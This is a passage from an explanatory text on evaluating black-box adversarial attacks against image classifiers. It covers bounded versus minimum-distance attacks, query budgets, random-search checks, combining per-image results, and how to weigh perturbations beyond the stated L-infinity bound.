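Running a bounded attack on the same 200 images, with the same bound and the same check on the saved files, is the quickest way to find out whether the zero is due to the attack or the model. Suya and colleagues conclude that attacks that don't estimate gradients tend to do better under a fixed L-infinity budget, while gradient-estimating attacks tend to do better at minimising distance. Square Attack is therefore a natural choice if the model returns scores. If it returns only labels, RayS is the closest substitute, although it is a minimum-distance attack.

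Suppose the second, bounded attack finds an adversarial example inside the box for 62 images. Then at least 31% of the 200 images are vulnerable at 8/255, and the first attack missed all 62. The 1.5% limit on the first attack's success rate is still correct. If the second attack used scores and the first used only labels, the result shows that those examples exist, but not that a label-only attacker could find them.

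Minimising distance does not by itself cause a low or zero success rate. Scionis and colleagues combined several white-box minimum-distance attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 defences they had not used to choose the combination. At the standard L-infinity bounds, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on five of the 13 defences and left robust accuracy only 0.2 points higher on average. If a minimum-distance attack finds nothing where a bounded attack finds 62 examples, the problem is probably that particular minimum-distance attack or its settings.

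If the bounded attack also finds nothing, the evaluator still has to test the attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to design an attack that never works on any model, and they recommend trying new attacks on models known to be weak. An attack that finds nothing within 8/255 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network is faulty. The same kind of test would have exposed the HopSkipJump plateau before anyone attributed it to a model's robustness.

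The next check is to double the query budget. If the success rate rises, the first budget was too small. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that black-box attacks needing over 100,000 queries were not unusual. Newer attacks need far fewer, so 5,000 queries may be enough for one method and far too few for another. If the success rate stays the same, that doesn't prove there are no adversarial examples within the bound, since a search stuck in a local minimum also stops improving.

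Random search is a slower check, but it needs only labels. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand random perturbations each. If any perturbation inside the box changes the label of an image on which the attack failed, the attack missed an adversarial example that random search found.

An evaluator who owns the model can also run a white-box attack, which uses the model's gradients. This attack has all the information a black-box attack has, plus the gradients, so it should do at least as well. If it fails on images where a black-box attack succeeds, the model's useful gradients may be masked, and the evaluator should adapt the white-box attack before relying on its result.

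Once several attacks have run, the report should combine their results image by image. If one attack succeeds within the bound on 30 of the 200 images and another on 40, the model is vulnerable on at least 40 images and possibly on 70, depending on how many the two sets share. Finding that overlap requires the results for each image. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the strongest result for each image instead of picking the attack with the best average.

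### What results beyond the bound are worth

A distance of 31/255 is still information about the model. Carlini and colleagues consider results outside a defence's stated limits "important and useful research", because they may show that the defence has limited practical value. But such results don't break the defence, since its designers never claimed to resist changes of that size. The invented attack doesn't refute a claim of robustness at 8/255, but it would refute a claim that the model keeps 60% accuracy at 32/255, where the model still classifies only 96 of the 220 images (44%) correctly.

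A good reason to give such results more weight is that real attackers don't have to respect ε. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter needs it to look acceptable to people, and it might still look acceptable with a change of 20/255 in a patterned background. Carlini and colleagues agree that norm bounds match real threats imperfectly, but defend them because they are well defined and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

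The argument supports publishing the distances and some of the images, so that readers can apply their own limit, but it doesn't justify calling the 98% a success rate at 8/255. Some of those images may be useless to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues say that noise with an L-infinity norm of 0.2, or 51/255, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. In the invented run, 18 of the 196 misclassified images lie beyond 64/255, where a wrong label may be weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

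Suya and colleagues also call for more realistic measures of success, but they want to count the attacker's computing time. Their evidence comes from transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on a local substitute model and then try them on the target. Papers usually give each transfer attack the same number of local steps. When Suya and colleagues gave each attack the same amount of time instead, some ran for more steps and succeeded more often.

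A query count leaves out computation done without querying the target model, so the report should also give the running time and the hardware. This matters less for an attack that spends most of its effort on queries than for mixed methods such as the one by Park and colleagues, which computes gradients on a substitute model to save queries to the target. Suya and colleagues also object that success rates don't show how much results vary between images and between tasks. Publishing the distance for each image would show the variation between images, but measuring the variation between tasks requires tests on other datasets and models.
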